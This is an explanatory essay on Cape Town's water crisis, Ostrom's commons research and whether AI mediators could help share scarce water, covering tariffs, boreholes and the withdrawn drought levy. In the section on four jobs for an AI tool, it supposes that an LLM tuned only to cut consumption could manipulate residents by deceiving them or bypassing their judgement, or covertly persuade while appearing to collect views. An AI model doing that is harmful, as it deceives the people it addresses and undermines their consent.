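# Could AI mediators help communities through acute water shortages and other crises over shared resources?

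## Shared water, sudden scarcity and what an AI mediator would do

A common-pool resource, or commons, is one that many people draw on, where each person's use leaves less for the others and keeping people out is hard. Fisheries, pastures, groundwater and irrigation canals are the usual examples. A city's reservoirs also qualify in a drought, because no one else can use the litre that one household takes, and the city can hardly cut a family off from drinking water. When such a supply runs short, the people who share it have to use less and decide who gives up what, sometimes within months.

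Cape Town, in South Africa, faced an acute water shortage between 2015 and 2018 and came close to shutting off most of its taps. Researchers have since built AI systems that help groups find common ground, many of them using large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read, write and converse. An AI mediator is an AI system that helps parties reach an agreement they accept, by drafting, summarising, questioning or proposing. No city is known to have used one in a water crisis, so any answer about whether one could help is an inference from Cape Town's experience and from experiments with AI systems elsewhere.

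### Why sharing goes wrong, and when it does not

Suppose ten households share a small reservoir in a dry summer. Watering the garden is worth 5 rand a day to each household. But each day that one household waters, the reservoir will run dry sooner, which costs the ten households 20 rand in total, or 2 rand each. A household that waters therefore comes out 3 rand ahead, whatever the other nine do. All ten have the same incentive, but if they all water, each gains 5 rand from its own garden and loses 20 rand from the combined effect of all ten, leaving it 15 rand a day worse off than if nobody had watered. With four million users instead of ten, a household's share of the damage from its own garden is almost nothing, so it gains nearly the full 5 rand by watering.

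Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* recounts that William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist, used the argument in 1832 to explain why cattle on common pastures were so puny. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made it famous with a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the extra animal, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the harm from the extra grazing, which totals −1 for the group. So every herdsman adds animals, and the pasture fails. Hardin saw state control and private property as the two ways out.

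The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career on a third. Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other and take the rules as given, but *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes people who talked and changed the rules. In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting, at times violently, over the best fishing spots. Members of the local cooperative experimented with ways to share them. Under the rules they settled on, the fishers draw lots for named sites each September, then move one site east every day until January and one site west every day until May, so that everyone gets a turn at the good spots. Hardly anyone cheats, because the fisher whose turn it is will be at the good spot early and will notice an intruder. The fishers have settled the few infractions at the coffeehouse.

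Other comparisons point the same way. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) cites a study of grassland across northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. About three-quarters of the pasture had degraded in the Russian part, under state collectives, and more than a third in the Chinese part, where the state had first collectivised the land and then divided it among households. In Mongolia, where herders kept their traditional group property, the figure was a tenth. The three countries differ in more than property law, so this comparison can't settle the matter. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports a better-controlled analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. With terrain and size held constant, farmer-run systems, whose dams were often made of mud, trees and stones, did better than government-run ones on physical condition, water supply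 and harvests.

Some groups do destroy what they share, and Ostrom never denied it. She looked for what long-lived arrangements had in common. The particular rules differed too much from place to place to yield a recipe, so she described eight broader features, which she called design principles:

1. Boundaries: everyone knows who may draw on the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit: what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute, and the rules suit local conditions.
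3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: the people who check the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Freedom to organise: outside authorities do not overturn the rules that users make.
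8. Nested layers: in a large system, small groups handle local matters and larger bodies handle what spills over between them.

Robust institutions have most of these features, fragile ones have some and failed ones have very few. This pattern among cases doesn't guarantee that a group adopting all eight will succeed.

### What talking does in the laboratory

Villages differ in too many ways to show which feature explains their outcomes. So in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) created a commons in the laboratory and compared talk alone, fines alone, and the two together. Ostrom reports the results of this line of experiments in her 2002 chapter.

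Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round. They can put tokens into an outside activity with a fixed return or into a shared resource whose return starts high and falls as the total rises. The group earns the most when it puts a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. Players who consider only their own payoff can be expected to put in 8 each, 64 in total, and earn 39 percent of what the group could have earned.

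Those figures fit a simple formula. If X is the total number of tokens in the shared resource, the group's net gain is proportional to X(72 − X), which is 1,296 at 36 tokens and 512 at 64. A player who puts in x tokens receives x(72 − X). If all eight players put in 4.5 tokens, each receives 162. If one cheats while the other seven still put in 4.5, that player can receive 305 by putting in 10 tokens, or 410 by putting in 20. Players with 25 tokens therefore have more to gain by cheating than players with 10, and the experiments support this. When players could not talk, the 25-token groups earned 21 percent of the maximum, well below even the prediction for selfish players.

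| What players with 25 tokens could do | Yield, % of the maximum | Yield after fees and fines, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21 | no fines |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once | 55 | no fines |
| Talk repeatedly | 73 | no fines |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85 | 67 |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines of their own | 93 | 90 |

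Repeated talk more than tripled the yield in the talk-only games, and groups with 10 tokens per player reached 99 percent of the maximum. This happened even though nobody enforced the players' promises, and standard game theory treats unenforced promises as worthless. Fines without talk left groups with less than if they had never had fines, because players paid a fee each time they fined somebody and did it far too often. The best results came from groups that talked and then voted for their own penalties. Players in these groups broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time.

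In a later experiment, reported in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, talking again raised cooperation. But players gained nothing from fining each other, whether or not they could also talk, which casts doubt on the earlier finding about fines.

Ostrom concludes that talk helps players do more than work out the best total and split it. They also need to promise each other something, see most of the others keep the promise, and complain when somebody has not. When an experimenter named Moir told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most, the announcement changed what they took from the resource for only one round, according to Ostrom. Another team found the same in a related game about contributions to a public good. This matters for AI tools because working out the best total is the part a computer does most easily.

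These small groups of people had equal stakes and full information, and they played for $15 to $25 over about an hour, so their situation was much simpler than a drought.

### The drought in Cape Town

Cape Town's municipal government supplies piped water to more than four million people, mostly from dams that fill with winter rain. Abajian, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Dodging Day Zero*, trace the shortage to a decade of below-average rainfall, and the acute phase began with low rainfall from 2015. The city imposed numbered restriction levels, each with its own water-use limits, rules and tariffs, and raised the level as the dams fell. In May 2017 rainfall in the region was the lowest since records began in the 1880s, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Cape Town Used Behavioral Science to Beat Its Water Crisis*. The mayor presented a water resilience plan in August, fines and lower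 pipe pressure followed in September, and the city issued its disaster plan in October. On 1 January 2018 it launched a campaign around Day Zero, the projected date on which dam storage would fall to 13.5 percent and the city would shut off most taps. On 18 January the mayor said the city was "very likely" to reach Day Zero on 21 April. From February the limit was 50 litres per person per day. In March the city announced that it had avoided Day Zero, and winter rain later began to refill the dams. Abajian and colleagues date the crisis from February 2017 to May 2018 and find that use of public water fell by about 50 percent from its level before the drought. SIWI's *How Cape Town saved itself from Day Zero* puts the city's total use at 1,200 to 1,500 million litres per day (MLD) in the peak summer months before the drought and about 650 MLD in November 2019.

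Johanna Brühl, a University of Cape Town researcher who has studied the city's measures, told SIWI that it is difficult to determine what each one achieved because the city introduced them together or in quick succession. Most explanations of why consumption fell are uncertain for the same reason.

### From a fishing village to four million strangers

Ostrom's work may not fully apply to a city like this, partly because shared rules take time to develop. The fishers of Alanya took more than a decade of trial and error to find theirs, while Cape Town had four months between its disaster plan and the 50-litre limit. Ostrom herself warned that outside changes can happen too fast for a group to adjust.

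The effect of group size is harder to judge. Many theorists expect large groups to do worse, and some scholars who studied irrigation and forestry groups in the field agree. But Ostrom also reviews several studies that compared many sites and did not find that smaller groups did better. One covered farmer-run irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users and another went up to 475, and neither found a clear relation between the number of users and performance. Cape Town has about four million people, more than 8,000 times as many as the largest of those systems, so these results don't show that a group of its size would do as well as a smaller one.

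At that scale, people no longer know each other. Ostrom and colleagues argue that people who can identify one another are more likely than strangers to build trust and norms of restraint. They add that technology now lets large groups watch one another's behaviour, which used to be possible only in small ones. Cape Town could monitor water use through meters, but the billing records that Abajian and colleagues used cover only around three-quarters of residents, because households in informal settlements don't appear in them. A meter reading is also a poor substitute for conversation in the coffeehouse, because it can show that a household used 900 litres yesterday but not whether a pipe burst or twelve people live there.

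Inequality doesn't have to prevent agreement either. In one laboratory commons, experimenters gave half the players three times as many tokens as the rest, and the group still came close to the best result once its members could talk. Ostrom thinks wealth matters mainly when it gives people different interests, as when industrial fishing firms can move on to other waters and village fishers cannot. Wealth seemed to divide people's interests in Cape Town too. Abajian and colleagues found that before the drought, households in the top tenth of property values used about twice as much water as those in the bottom tenth. A rich household could also pay for its own well, which left it with less to fear from Day Zero.

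Cape Town did worst on the design principle of collective choice. The city wrote the limits, not the people who had to live within them. It did impose sanctions, including flow-restricting devices fitted at the owner's expense, but in the laboratory, groups earned much less under imposed fines than under fines they had voted for. Capetonians do elect their council, and an emergency leaves no time for four million people to deliberate. These are fair objections, but they also imply that a government was managing demand, rather than a community governing its own commons as Ostrom described.

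There is a case on the other side, and it comes from Ostrom's own model of when people change their rules. Each user compares the benefit expected under new rules, BN, with the benefit under the old ones, BO. The difference, D = BN − BO, has to outweigh the sum of three costs:

D > C1 + C2 + C3

Here C1 is the time and effort of devising and agreeing on the rules, C2 is the short-term cost of changing habits, and C3 is the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. New rules become feasible once the inequality holds for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt them.

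An approaching Day Zero raises D for nearly everyone at once. Ostrom allows that groups which lack many of the favourable conditions can still organise when everybody understands that the benefit is very high. The main obstacle is C1, the effort of agreeing on new rules. Eight people can agree on a formula quickly, but four million can't meet, and no committee could read submissions from all of them. An AI mediator could plausibly reduce C1, because an LLM can read and sort far more text than a committee can. It would do much less about C2, the burden of adopting the new rules, because residents would still have to carry buckets of shower water to the toilet.

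Making agreement easier also doesn't settle whose agreement counts. Ostrom points out that a winning coalition can adopt rules that favour its own members and impose losses on everyone else, and that rules are much harder to enforce when many people expect to lose by them. A mediator that helped a city's well-connected suburbs agree quickly among themselves might make this worse. The rules would lack legitimacy, which a decision has when people have reason to accept it even if they lose by it.

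### Four jobs for an AI tool

In a shortage like Cape Town's, an AI tool could summarise what people want, draft terms they could accept, compute allocations or tariffs, or send messages meant to change behaviour. Only summarising and drafting are mediation because, unlike the other uses, they let the people concerned say no.

Ostrom has a useful passage on this, written long before any such software. She imagines herders who share a meadow and hire a private arbitrator. The arbitrator does not impose an agreement on them. The herders write their own contract, from what they know about the meadow and each other, and the arbitrator helps them settle disputes within rules they have already accepted. (In law an arbitrator usually hands down a binding decision, so her figure is closer to what most people would call a mediator.)

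Summarising is the most modest of the four jobs and perhaps the most useful when time is short. People who have a pool at home and people who share a tap in a settlement will want to protect different uses of water, and officials may not guess which. A tool that processes thousands of submissions and shows which uses people would give up last, and where they disagree, helps the parties understand each other before anyone makes a proposal. A summary that omits the minority view does damage because it looks neutral. Summarising counts as mediation as long as people can check the summary and correct it.

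Drafting goes a step further, with the tool proposing wording that the parties can accept, amend or reject. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an LLM-based system that drafts common positions for groups. The laboratory results give some reason to expect drafting to help, since players spent much of their talk looking for a joint plan and a formula for sharing. The results also suggest a limit, because people have to make promises themselves, and residents who individually send their views to a machine and get a text back haven't promised their neighbours anything. A draft that a street committee or a group of farmers argues over in person is probably much closer to what worked in the laboratory than a single text for a whole city.

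An allocation tool computes or recommends who receives how much of a resource, or at what price. Fifty litres a day for each of four million people comes to 200 MLD, not counting hospitals, factories or leaks. Software can do that sum, project when the dams will reach 13.5 percent, and test how a different limit would change that date. It can't establish that an equal amount per person is fair to someone who is ill, or to a business that will close without water. Cape Town already did much of this allocation without AI, by using tariffs to ration water. A computed allocation that takes effect whether or not people agree to it is administration, not mediation, and the behaviour of Moir's players is a warning that people may not follow the right answer just because it is announced. The same calculation can serve mediation when the parties ask for it, for example to see how much longer the water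 would last under each proposal.

Messages meant to change behaviour are the furthest from mediation, because the sender has already decided what the recipients should do and they are not parties to the decision. SIWI reports that during the drought the city wrote to heavy users that they used excessive amounts of water compared with others. This is a social norm message, which tells people how their behaviour compares with that of others, or what others approve of. An LLM could write a different one for every household. Such messages can be honest. True figures about dam levels give people a reason to save water, and a city that withheld them would be treating its residents badly. But messages can also manipulate people, by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons. If an operator tunes a system only to reduce consumption, nothing in that goal favours honest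 messages over manipulative ones.

One LLM could do all four jobs, even in a single conversation. A resident answering a chatbot's questions about water use could not easily tell whether it was collecting views for a summary or choosing the words most likely to persuade them to take shorter showers.

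## How Cape Town's water prices worked, and who left the system

Cape Town rationed water partly by price, a job that an allocation tool could take on. The city bills most households every month under an increasing block tariff, in which each further block of monthly use costs more per unit. The aim is to keep water for drinking and washing cheap and to charge more for water used on lawns and in pools. Richer households usually use more, so they also pay part of the cost of supplying poorer ones. Until July 2018 the city charged by volume alone, and those charges had to cover fixed costs as well as the cost of each extra litre.

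### The price of 10 and 20 kilolitres

Abajian and colleagues list the tariff at each change, converted to December 2019 rand. The table shows three of these tariffs for households without low-income support, and the resulting monthly bills. A kilolitre (kl) is 1,000 litres.

| Monthly use | July 2015 | February 2018 | July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 kl, rand per kl | 0 | 28.22 | 15.04 |
| 6 to 10.5 kl | 11.86 | 49.46 | 21.40 |
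| 10.5 to 20 kl | 17.00 | 107.51 | 30.39 |
| 20 to 35 kl | 25.18 | 322.54 | 30.39 |
| 35 to 50 kl | 31.11 | 860.09 | 66.70 |
| Over 50 kl | 41.02 | 860.09 | 66.70 |
| **Bill for 10 kl, rand** | 47 | 367 | 176 |
| **Bill for 20 kl, rand** | 215 | 1,413 | 475 |

In July 2015, a household that used 10 kl of water paid nothing for the first 6 kl and R11.86 for each of the other 4, or R47 in total. A household that used 20 kl also got the first 6 kl free, then paid R11.86 for each of the next 4.5 kl and R17.00 for each of the last 9.5. Its bill was R215, about four and a half times as much for twice the water. By February 2018, when the limit was 50 litres per person per day, the bill for 10 kl had risen nearly eightfold to R367. A household that had halved its use from 20 kl to 10 kl since 2015 was therefore paying more than its original R215.

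In a schedule from 2026, the price per kilolitre also rises with use. In 2026 rand, it is R24.32 for the first 6 kl, R33.42 from there up to 10.5 kl, R49.96 up to 35 kl and R96.37 beyond that. At these rates, 10 kl costs R280 and 20 kl costs R771.

The city has different rules for low-income households, which it calls indigent. From July 2016 a household qualified automatically if its property was worth less than R400,000, and others could apply. In February 2018 indigent households still got their first 6 kl free, paid R16.74 per kl for the next 4.5 kl and received a monthly grant of R164, so a household that used 10 kl owed nothing. Above 10.5 kl they paid R107.51 per kl, the same as everyone else, and a household that used 20 kl owed R932 even after the grant.

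### Who cut their use

To see who responded, Abajian and colleagues matched the city's residential water bills from July 2014 to December 2019 to its 2016 property valuations, which they used as a stand-in for long-run income. The bills don't cover informal settlements, and the researchers dropped blocks of flats and other properties where one meter didn't match one household. They sorted the remaining properties, just over half a million, into ten equal-sized groups by value.

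Before the drought, the richest tenth of households used an average of 29.7 kilolitres of water a month and the poorest tenth used 13.8. Total use then fell by about half. Between 2016 and 2018 the richest tenth cut its use of city water by 74.5 percent and the poorest tenth by 28.9 percent, so by 2018 the richest households were taking less from the city than the poorest. By late 2019 prices were almost back to normal, but the earlier gap in use had not returned.

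Rich households may simply have become frugal. They may also have found other water, and the bills can't distinguish the two.

### Green gardens and falling groundwater

Satellite images helped with this. Healthy plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light (NIR) and little red light, so a standard index of greenness compares the two:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

The researchers calculated this index for residential land, leaving out trees, buildings and wild vegetation, and removed the effect of recent rain. In 2016 the richest tenth's properties scored about 0.2 higher than the poorest tenth's. If rich households had stopped watering, the gap should have narrowed as their gardens dried out. The gap changed by 0.009 between 2016 and 2018, less than the margin of error, so somebody was still watering those gardens, although the water could have come from a rain tank or a bath as easily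 as from a borehole.

Applications for drilling licences are more direct evidence of groundwater use. They jumped in February 2017, shortly after a large price rise for heavy users, and by the end of 2019 the richest tenth had filed 29.7 percent of the applications that the researchers could match to a property. Households that applied cut their city water use by about 14 percent more than similar households that did not. But the applications are a poor count of boreholes, since a door-to-door survey in Newlands, a wealthy suburb, found that only about one borehole in ten had a licence. Some applicants may have been registering boreholes they already had.

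The last piece of evidence comes from 11 wells that the national water department uses to monitor groundwater. The water table near the six wells in richer neighbourhoods began to drop at the start of the crisis, by roughly a metre a year, comparable to the decline under Mexico City and Beijing. It stayed largely steady near the five in poorer neighbourhoods. The sample is small, and farms or factories may have pumped some of the water. Still, the licences and the water table changed at about the same time and in the same kind of neighbourhood, and neither depends on the satellite images. Together, the three kinds of evidence are hard to explain without a lot of private drilling.

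### How one household's borehole raises another's bill

Abajian and colleagues built a simple model of what happens next, with one rich household, one poor household and a utility that must cover its costs. The tariffs in the table are enough to show how the model works.

Suppose the rich household uses 30 kl a month and the poor one 14, close to the averages for the top and bottom tenths. Under the July 2015 tariff, and ignoring low-income support, they pay R467 and R113 a month. When the drought comes, the utility has less water to sell, so it raises prices until people want no more than it can supply. At February 2018 prices, the rich household's 30 kl would cost R4,639 a month. If a borehole could supply 15 of those kilolitres for the garden, the bill would fall to R876, saving about R3,760 a month.

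Drillers around Cape Town charged R30,000 to R180,000 for a borehole. The cheapest would pay for itself in about eight months at these water prices, compared with more than seven years at 2015 prices.

The poor household has no such option. Average income in the poorest tenth was about R46,000 a year, and even a shallow well, at R6,500 to R8,500, would have taken 14 to 18 percent of that. The household also has less to gain. Groundwater in Cape Town isn't safe to drink without treatment, and a family that uses most of its water indoors can't replace much of it from a well. In the model, a household drills when

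u(m_d + λ) − c_d − c(m_d) ≥ u(m) − c(m)

Here u is the value the household gets from water, λ is what the well yields, and c_d is the cost of drilling. The household buys m from the city if it has no well and m_d if it has one, and c( ) is the city's bill for that amount. Higher prices reduce the right-hand side more, because a household without a well buys more city water. A high enough c_d rules out drilling for poor households at any likely water price.

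During the drought, the drilling helps everyone who relies on the dams. Each kilolitre from a borehole is one that the city doesn't have to supply, so prices needn't rise as far. When the rains return, though, prices go back to their 2015 level, but the rich household has already paid for its borehole and keeps using it. It now buys 15 kl for R130. The utility's income from the two households drops from R580 to R243, and the poor household's share of that income rises from about a fifth to nearly half, although its bill is still R113. If the utility's fixed costs haven't changed, it has to raise prices to cover them, and the poor household then pays more for the same 14 kl. In the extreme case, which economists call a death spiral, each price rise drives away more customers and so forces another rise.

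### What would have happened without drilling

A larger version of the model has ten types of household, one for each decile of property value. The researchers fitted it to prices and water use before and during the crisis, then simulated the same period without drilling. They estimate that drilling lowered demand for city water by 5.3 percent in February and March 2018 and by 4.9 percent that October and November. They estimate that the city's revenue fell by more, 12.4 and 11.4 percent, because the lost sales were mostly to richer households paying high rates.

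If nobody had drilled for water, the city would have had to raise the crisis price in the 6 to 10.5 kilolitre block by another 50 percent, from R46 to R69 per kilolitre, to bring use down to the same level. In the model, that block sets the price of the last litre for every household without low-income support.

Drilling therefore mattered for prices and revenue but played only a small part in avoiding Day Zero. Use fell by about 50 percent in all, and drilling cut what was left by 5.3 percent, which is roughly 3 of those 50 percentage points. Households must have achieved most of the rest by using less water, reusing it, or collecting rain.

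The estimates are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. The researchers had no count of boreholes, so they multiplied the number of licence applications by about ten to allow for unlicensed drilling. They compared what the fifth decile of households used and paid before and during the crisis, and estimated that a 10 percent price rise cuts use by about 6 percent. This method attributes the whole change in use to price, including any part caused by other changes such as the restrictions, the city's campaigns and the fear of Day Zero. A second method, which followed individual households over time, gave about 4 percent.

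### The fixed charge

In 2019, with tariffs back to normal, the city was billing 22 percent less for water by volume than in 2015. It had begun to close this gap in July 2018 by adding a monthly fixed charge based on the width of a property's water connection. Most of the households that had to pay were charged R56 or R100. Indigent households were exempt, but they lost their grant and got 10.5 kl free each month instead of 6.

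With the fixed charge included, total billing was about 4 percent higher than before the drought. Abajian and colleagues estimate that without the charge, the price in the 6 to 10.5 kl block would have had to rise by another 50 percent to bring in the same money. They find that without the whole set of changes, the richest households would have paid 51.8 percent less after the drought.

According to VoxDev's *Avoiding day zero* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, the lowest-income households carried a larger share of the cost of water than the wealthiest at the peak of the crisis. After the drought, the poorest tenths of households paid a slightly smaller share than before it, and households in the middle took over most of what the rich no longer paid. The exemptions therefore protected the poorest from the shift, though not perfectly. Once prices had fallen, the old grant would have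 been worth more to them than the extra free water.

Pipe width is a crude indicator of wealth. In July 2025 the city introduced fixed charges for water, sanitation and cleaning based on property value. The South African Property Owners' Association and AfriForum challenged the charges in court, and the Western Cape High Court ruled in their favour on 30 April 2026 (Petersen, 2026, *High court strikes down Cape Town’s 'unlawful' fixed municipal charges*).

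The case depended on what kind of charge this was. GroundUp's *Court declares Cape Town’s new fixed charges unconstitutional* (2026) explains that under the Constitution a municipality may levy property rates, charges for services, surcharges on those charges, and taxes that other legislation allows. The city argued that its charge was a lawful tariff for services and that it already used property values to work out rebates. The judges disagreed because fees for a service must be proportional to its use, and these were not. They also found that the charges were not valid property rates, because the city had set them by bands of value instead of as a fixed amount per rand, and had not adopted a rates policy, which needs public comment. The court set the charges aside from 30 June 2026. In The Citizen's *Cape Town tariff model set aside by court ‘most equitable’ option* (2026), the city still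 maintained that its model was the fairest way to pay for services and warned that the ruling would hurt the poor.

Abajian and colleagues argue that fixed charges help with inequality only if they fall mainly on high-income households, and suggest property values as one way to identify those households. The court left the city less freedom to target charges this way than their model assumes.

### Why residents could think the tariffs had failed

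Matikinca, Ziervogel and Enqvist interviewed and surveyed residents, who thought the tariffs were ineffective and unfair. The residents and the economists can both be right, even though billing data show that water use halved as prices soared and that the richest households cut the most, because the two groups were looking at different things.

Many rich households stopped using city water outdoors, which is what the tariff needed to achieve, but their neighbours had no easy way to tell. Residents couldn't read the meter next door. They could see the gardens, and those in rich suburbs stayed about as green relative to those in poor ones as they had been before. To a passer-by, it would have looked as if the rich were paying the higher price and watering as usual. Sceptics of the tariff's effectiveness were also right in a sense, because boreholes draw on a shared source too, so part of the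 saving recorded in the bills was a move from the dams to the aquifer.

Residents may also have judged by their own households. Someone who saved water because they feared Day Zero, or because the rules required it, could truthfully say that the price made no difference. The economists' estimate of how people respond to prices can't rule that out.

The residents' case is stronger on fairness. The tariff charges for the litres used at each meter, regardless of how many people share it. Four people who each use exactly the 50-litre daily limit need 6 kl in a 30-day month, and ten people need 15 kl. At the standard February 2018 rates, the smaller household paid R169, or R42 a person, and the larger paid R876, or R88 a person. Low-income support reduced the burden for some households, but they still faced the steep rates above 10.5 kl, and quite a few households in the poorest tenth used more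 than that.

Some people did what the city asked and still paid more for water. Such bills can easily make people suspect that the city wants the money, and that suspicion has outlasted the drought. Cape Town introduced Level 1 restrictions on 1 December 2026, asking everyone to use at least 10 percent less water. Schutters (2026) reports in *Counting the cost of the preemptive Cape Town water restrictions* that people in neighbourhood WhatsApp groups were soon suggesting this might be a way to collect more revenue.

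All of this could happen even if residents had the facts right. A price can reduce demand and still put the most strain on people who have little water use left to cut, while others pay to leave the system.

### What an allocation tool would have had to predict

Software could at least check a tariff before a council adopts it, by calculating the bill for every level of use and household size. Such a check could catch errors like the one in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. Slabbert (2026), in *Cape Town and Tshwane impose water restrictions as El Niño fears grow*, reports that a tariff blunder there could reward heavy users instead of penalising them.

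Predicting what people will do is much harder. Suppose Cape Town had used a tool in late 2016 to set prices that would bring use down to what the dams could supply. The obvious method is to estimate from old bills how use responds to price, then solve for the price that hits the target. But the top rate rose from R41 per kilolitre in mid-2015 to R860 in February 2018, so the old bills held little evidence about prices in that range. They also came from years when drilling for water was rarely worth the money. A tool trained on them would have allowed for people buying less water or paying more, but not for people leaving the system, at least in part, and staying out when prices fell.

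Whether that mistake matters depends on the goal. If the city only wanted to keep the dams above 13.5 percent until the rain came, drilling would help, because use would fall faster than forecast. But the city would later lose revenue, and those who stayed on the system would face higher bills. So the tool would need to plan over years, and somebody would have to tell it how much future revenue the city should risk to get through one summer, which is a political choice. The researchers' own simple model doesn't account for households or the utility planning ahead, even though they built it knowing how the crisis ended.

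Better software would not have supplied the missing data either. Perhaps nine boreholes in ten had no licence, and the city did little to monitor private groundwater use before 2018. Households in informal settlements had no bills. For households with bills, a tool would also need to know how many people shared each meter. Property value was the best available guide to income, but the correlation between the two was only 0.49 in a survey of 433 households. A general revaluation in June 2019 took many households in the fourth decile off low-income support, although a revaluation does not raise a household's income.

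An AI mediator could fill some of these gaps by asking residents about their circumstances, starting with how many people live in each home. It would learn less from owners of unlicensed boreholes, who have good reason not to disclose them. That matters because groundwater is also a shared resource, with very little regulation. A tool that tracked only dam levels would have counted each new borehole as water saved, while the water table under the richer neighbourhoods fell by about a metre a year.

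## The drought charge Cape Town withdrew, and the disputes over fairness

By the end of 2017, Capetonians had cut their water use so much that the city was running short of money. It projected a deficit of R1.7 billion in water and sanitation for the financial year to June 2018. The mayor, Patricia de Lille, explained in *Why the drought charge is needed* that the cost of running and repairing the network does not fall in proportion to the amount of water the city sells. To cover the shortfall, the city proposed a drought charge, a temporary levy based on property value. On 5 December 2017 the council voted to ask the public about the charge, hoping to introduce it on 1 February.

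Under the city's notice, published by Cape Coastal Homes (2017), owners of homes worth more than R400,000 and business premises worth more than R50,000 would have paid an extra 10 to 11 percent of their property rates. That was R35 a month for a home worth R600,000 (TimesLIVE, *Cape to shell out even more for water*, 2017) and R2,800 a month for one worth R50 million (Coetzee, 2018). About 464,200 of the city's 707,800 households would have paid an average of R73 a month, or roughly R400 million a year in total. The city expected the charge to raise R1 billion a year, so businesses would have paid more than half, although most of the recorded objections were about households.

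The city defended the charge mainly on the basis of ability to pay. A council report quoted by TimesLIVE called a charge on property values "the most progressive of the options" and the fairest to poor households. The obvious alternative was higher tariffs. Xanthea Limberg, the mayoral committee member for water, told the local newspaper Table Talk that the city did not want massive tariff increases for everyone, because each later increase would build on them. She also promised that households that had saved as much water as the city asked would generally pay no more for water, including the levy, than they had at the start of the crisis.

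Many residents still felt that the city was punishing them for doing what it had asked. Steenkamp (2018), in *Why the drought levy tabled by Cape Town's mayor is unfair*, pointed out that the owner of a R2 million home may use less water than the owner of a R400,000 home and would still pay more. Many people had bought rain tanks and grey-water systems, which reuse water from baths and washing machines, without any rebate from the city. These could raise the property's value and therefore the levy. Winter (2017), in *Cape Town’s drought levy*, worried that the levy would discourage such investments when the city could be helping owners share their water with neighbours.

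A levy that doesn't depend on use doesn't change how much people save by using one litre less, so it would hardly have changed what a new tank was worth. The stronger complaint is that the city was changing the terms after people had spent their money. The city also gave different accounts of what the levy was for. In late November de Lille said it would fund new sources of water, and in January she said it would cover the shortfall in running costs. Camps Bay Ratepayers' *City of Cape Town seeks to tax citizens* (2018), a campaigning text, accused the city of marketing a budget repair as a water project. The levy would have raised about R3.4 billion over its planned life, twice the deficit. Some residents found this suspicious, although the deficit was for one year only.

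Steenkamp also thought the levy might be unlawful, but no court considered it. GroundUp reported in 2026 that the High Court had struck down the city's later fixed charges based on property value, though on different grounds.

### 61,002 comments and a divided council

Two days after the council's vote, resident Sandra Dickson launched an online petition that sent each visitor's comment to the city. It had gathered 1,313 comments and signatures by 11 December. Some residents saw holding the consultation over the Christmas holidays as a sign of bad faith, and the city extended its deadline from 12 to 15 January.

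News reports disagree about the final number of comments. *#WaterCrisis* (2018), a Cape Argus story on motoring.co.za, gives 66,000. BusinessLIVE's *Cape Town cans proposed water tariff after tens of thousands of comments*, which lists the findings of the report to the council, gives 61,002, as do the Camps Bay campaigners. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Coetzee gives 59,100 on 14 January and Cape Business News' *Cape Town drought charge as early as February* gives 60,000 when comments closed. About 55,000 came through Dickson's site.

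By the time the council met on 19 January, officials had categorised 36,444 comments, or 60 percent of the total. Of these, 34.8 percent called the levy unfair and punitive, 21.9 percent blamed bad planning and 14.6 percent said that residents were overtaxed. The council couldn't know what the other 24,558 comments said, so the share of all comments calling the levy unfair and punitive could have been anything from 21 to 61 percent. The uncategorised comments were probably similar to the rest, since most of them must have come through the same site.

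*Curve balls and chaos at Cape Town council meeting reveal political games* (van der Merwe, 2018) describes insults, booing and a walkout at the meeting by the African National Congress (ANC), the main opposition in the city. Fiona Abrahams, an ANC councillor, complained that officials had promised councillors all the comments on disc but had given them only a summary. Abrahams also asked whether the U-turn on the levy had come from the public or from the Democratic Alliance (DA), which governed the city.

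The DA's federal executive suspended de Lille from all party activities in December, according to Engineering News' *Managers focused on furniture needs, not water*. Steenkamp, writing on 16 January, reported that the same executive had told DA councillors to vote against the levy. On 19 January the council dropped the levy, removed some of de Lille's powers over the drought and approved a much steeper tariff for households using more than 6 kl a month.

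Many objectors had asked for a charge based on use, but such a charge could also reach poorer households that the levy would have exempted, since indigent households paid the full rates above 10.5 kl. *Drought, water management, and social equity* (2022) also finds that the drought measures placed a disproportionate financial burden on low-income communities. In the city's defence, it needed people to use less water as well as pay more, and the levy would not have reduced use. The new tariff also brought in a lot of money, and the city's water and sanitation revenue for the year was about R0.7 billion below the original budget, a much smaller gap than it had feared.

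### Flow limits in poor homes

Other disputes about fairness began long before the levy. Since 2007 the city had been fitting lower-income homes with water management devices, which sit at the meter and shut off the water once the household has used its daily allowance, typically 350 litres. In GroundUp's *Water curbs*, Limberg defends the programme, arguing that the city repairs the household's leaks at its own expense, writes off its debt and spares it huge bills from unnoticed leaks. These are real benefits for a family already in arrears.

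The Environmental Monitoring Group, a South African NGO, sees the devices as punishment. Joubert and Ziervogel (2019) set out its objections in *Day Zero*. The group says that families often agreed to the devices under pressure, that the water can run out before people have met their basic needs, and that the allowance assumes a household of four. The 350-litre allowance gives four people about 87 litres each, but it gives eight people 44, less than the 50-litre limit at the height of the drought.

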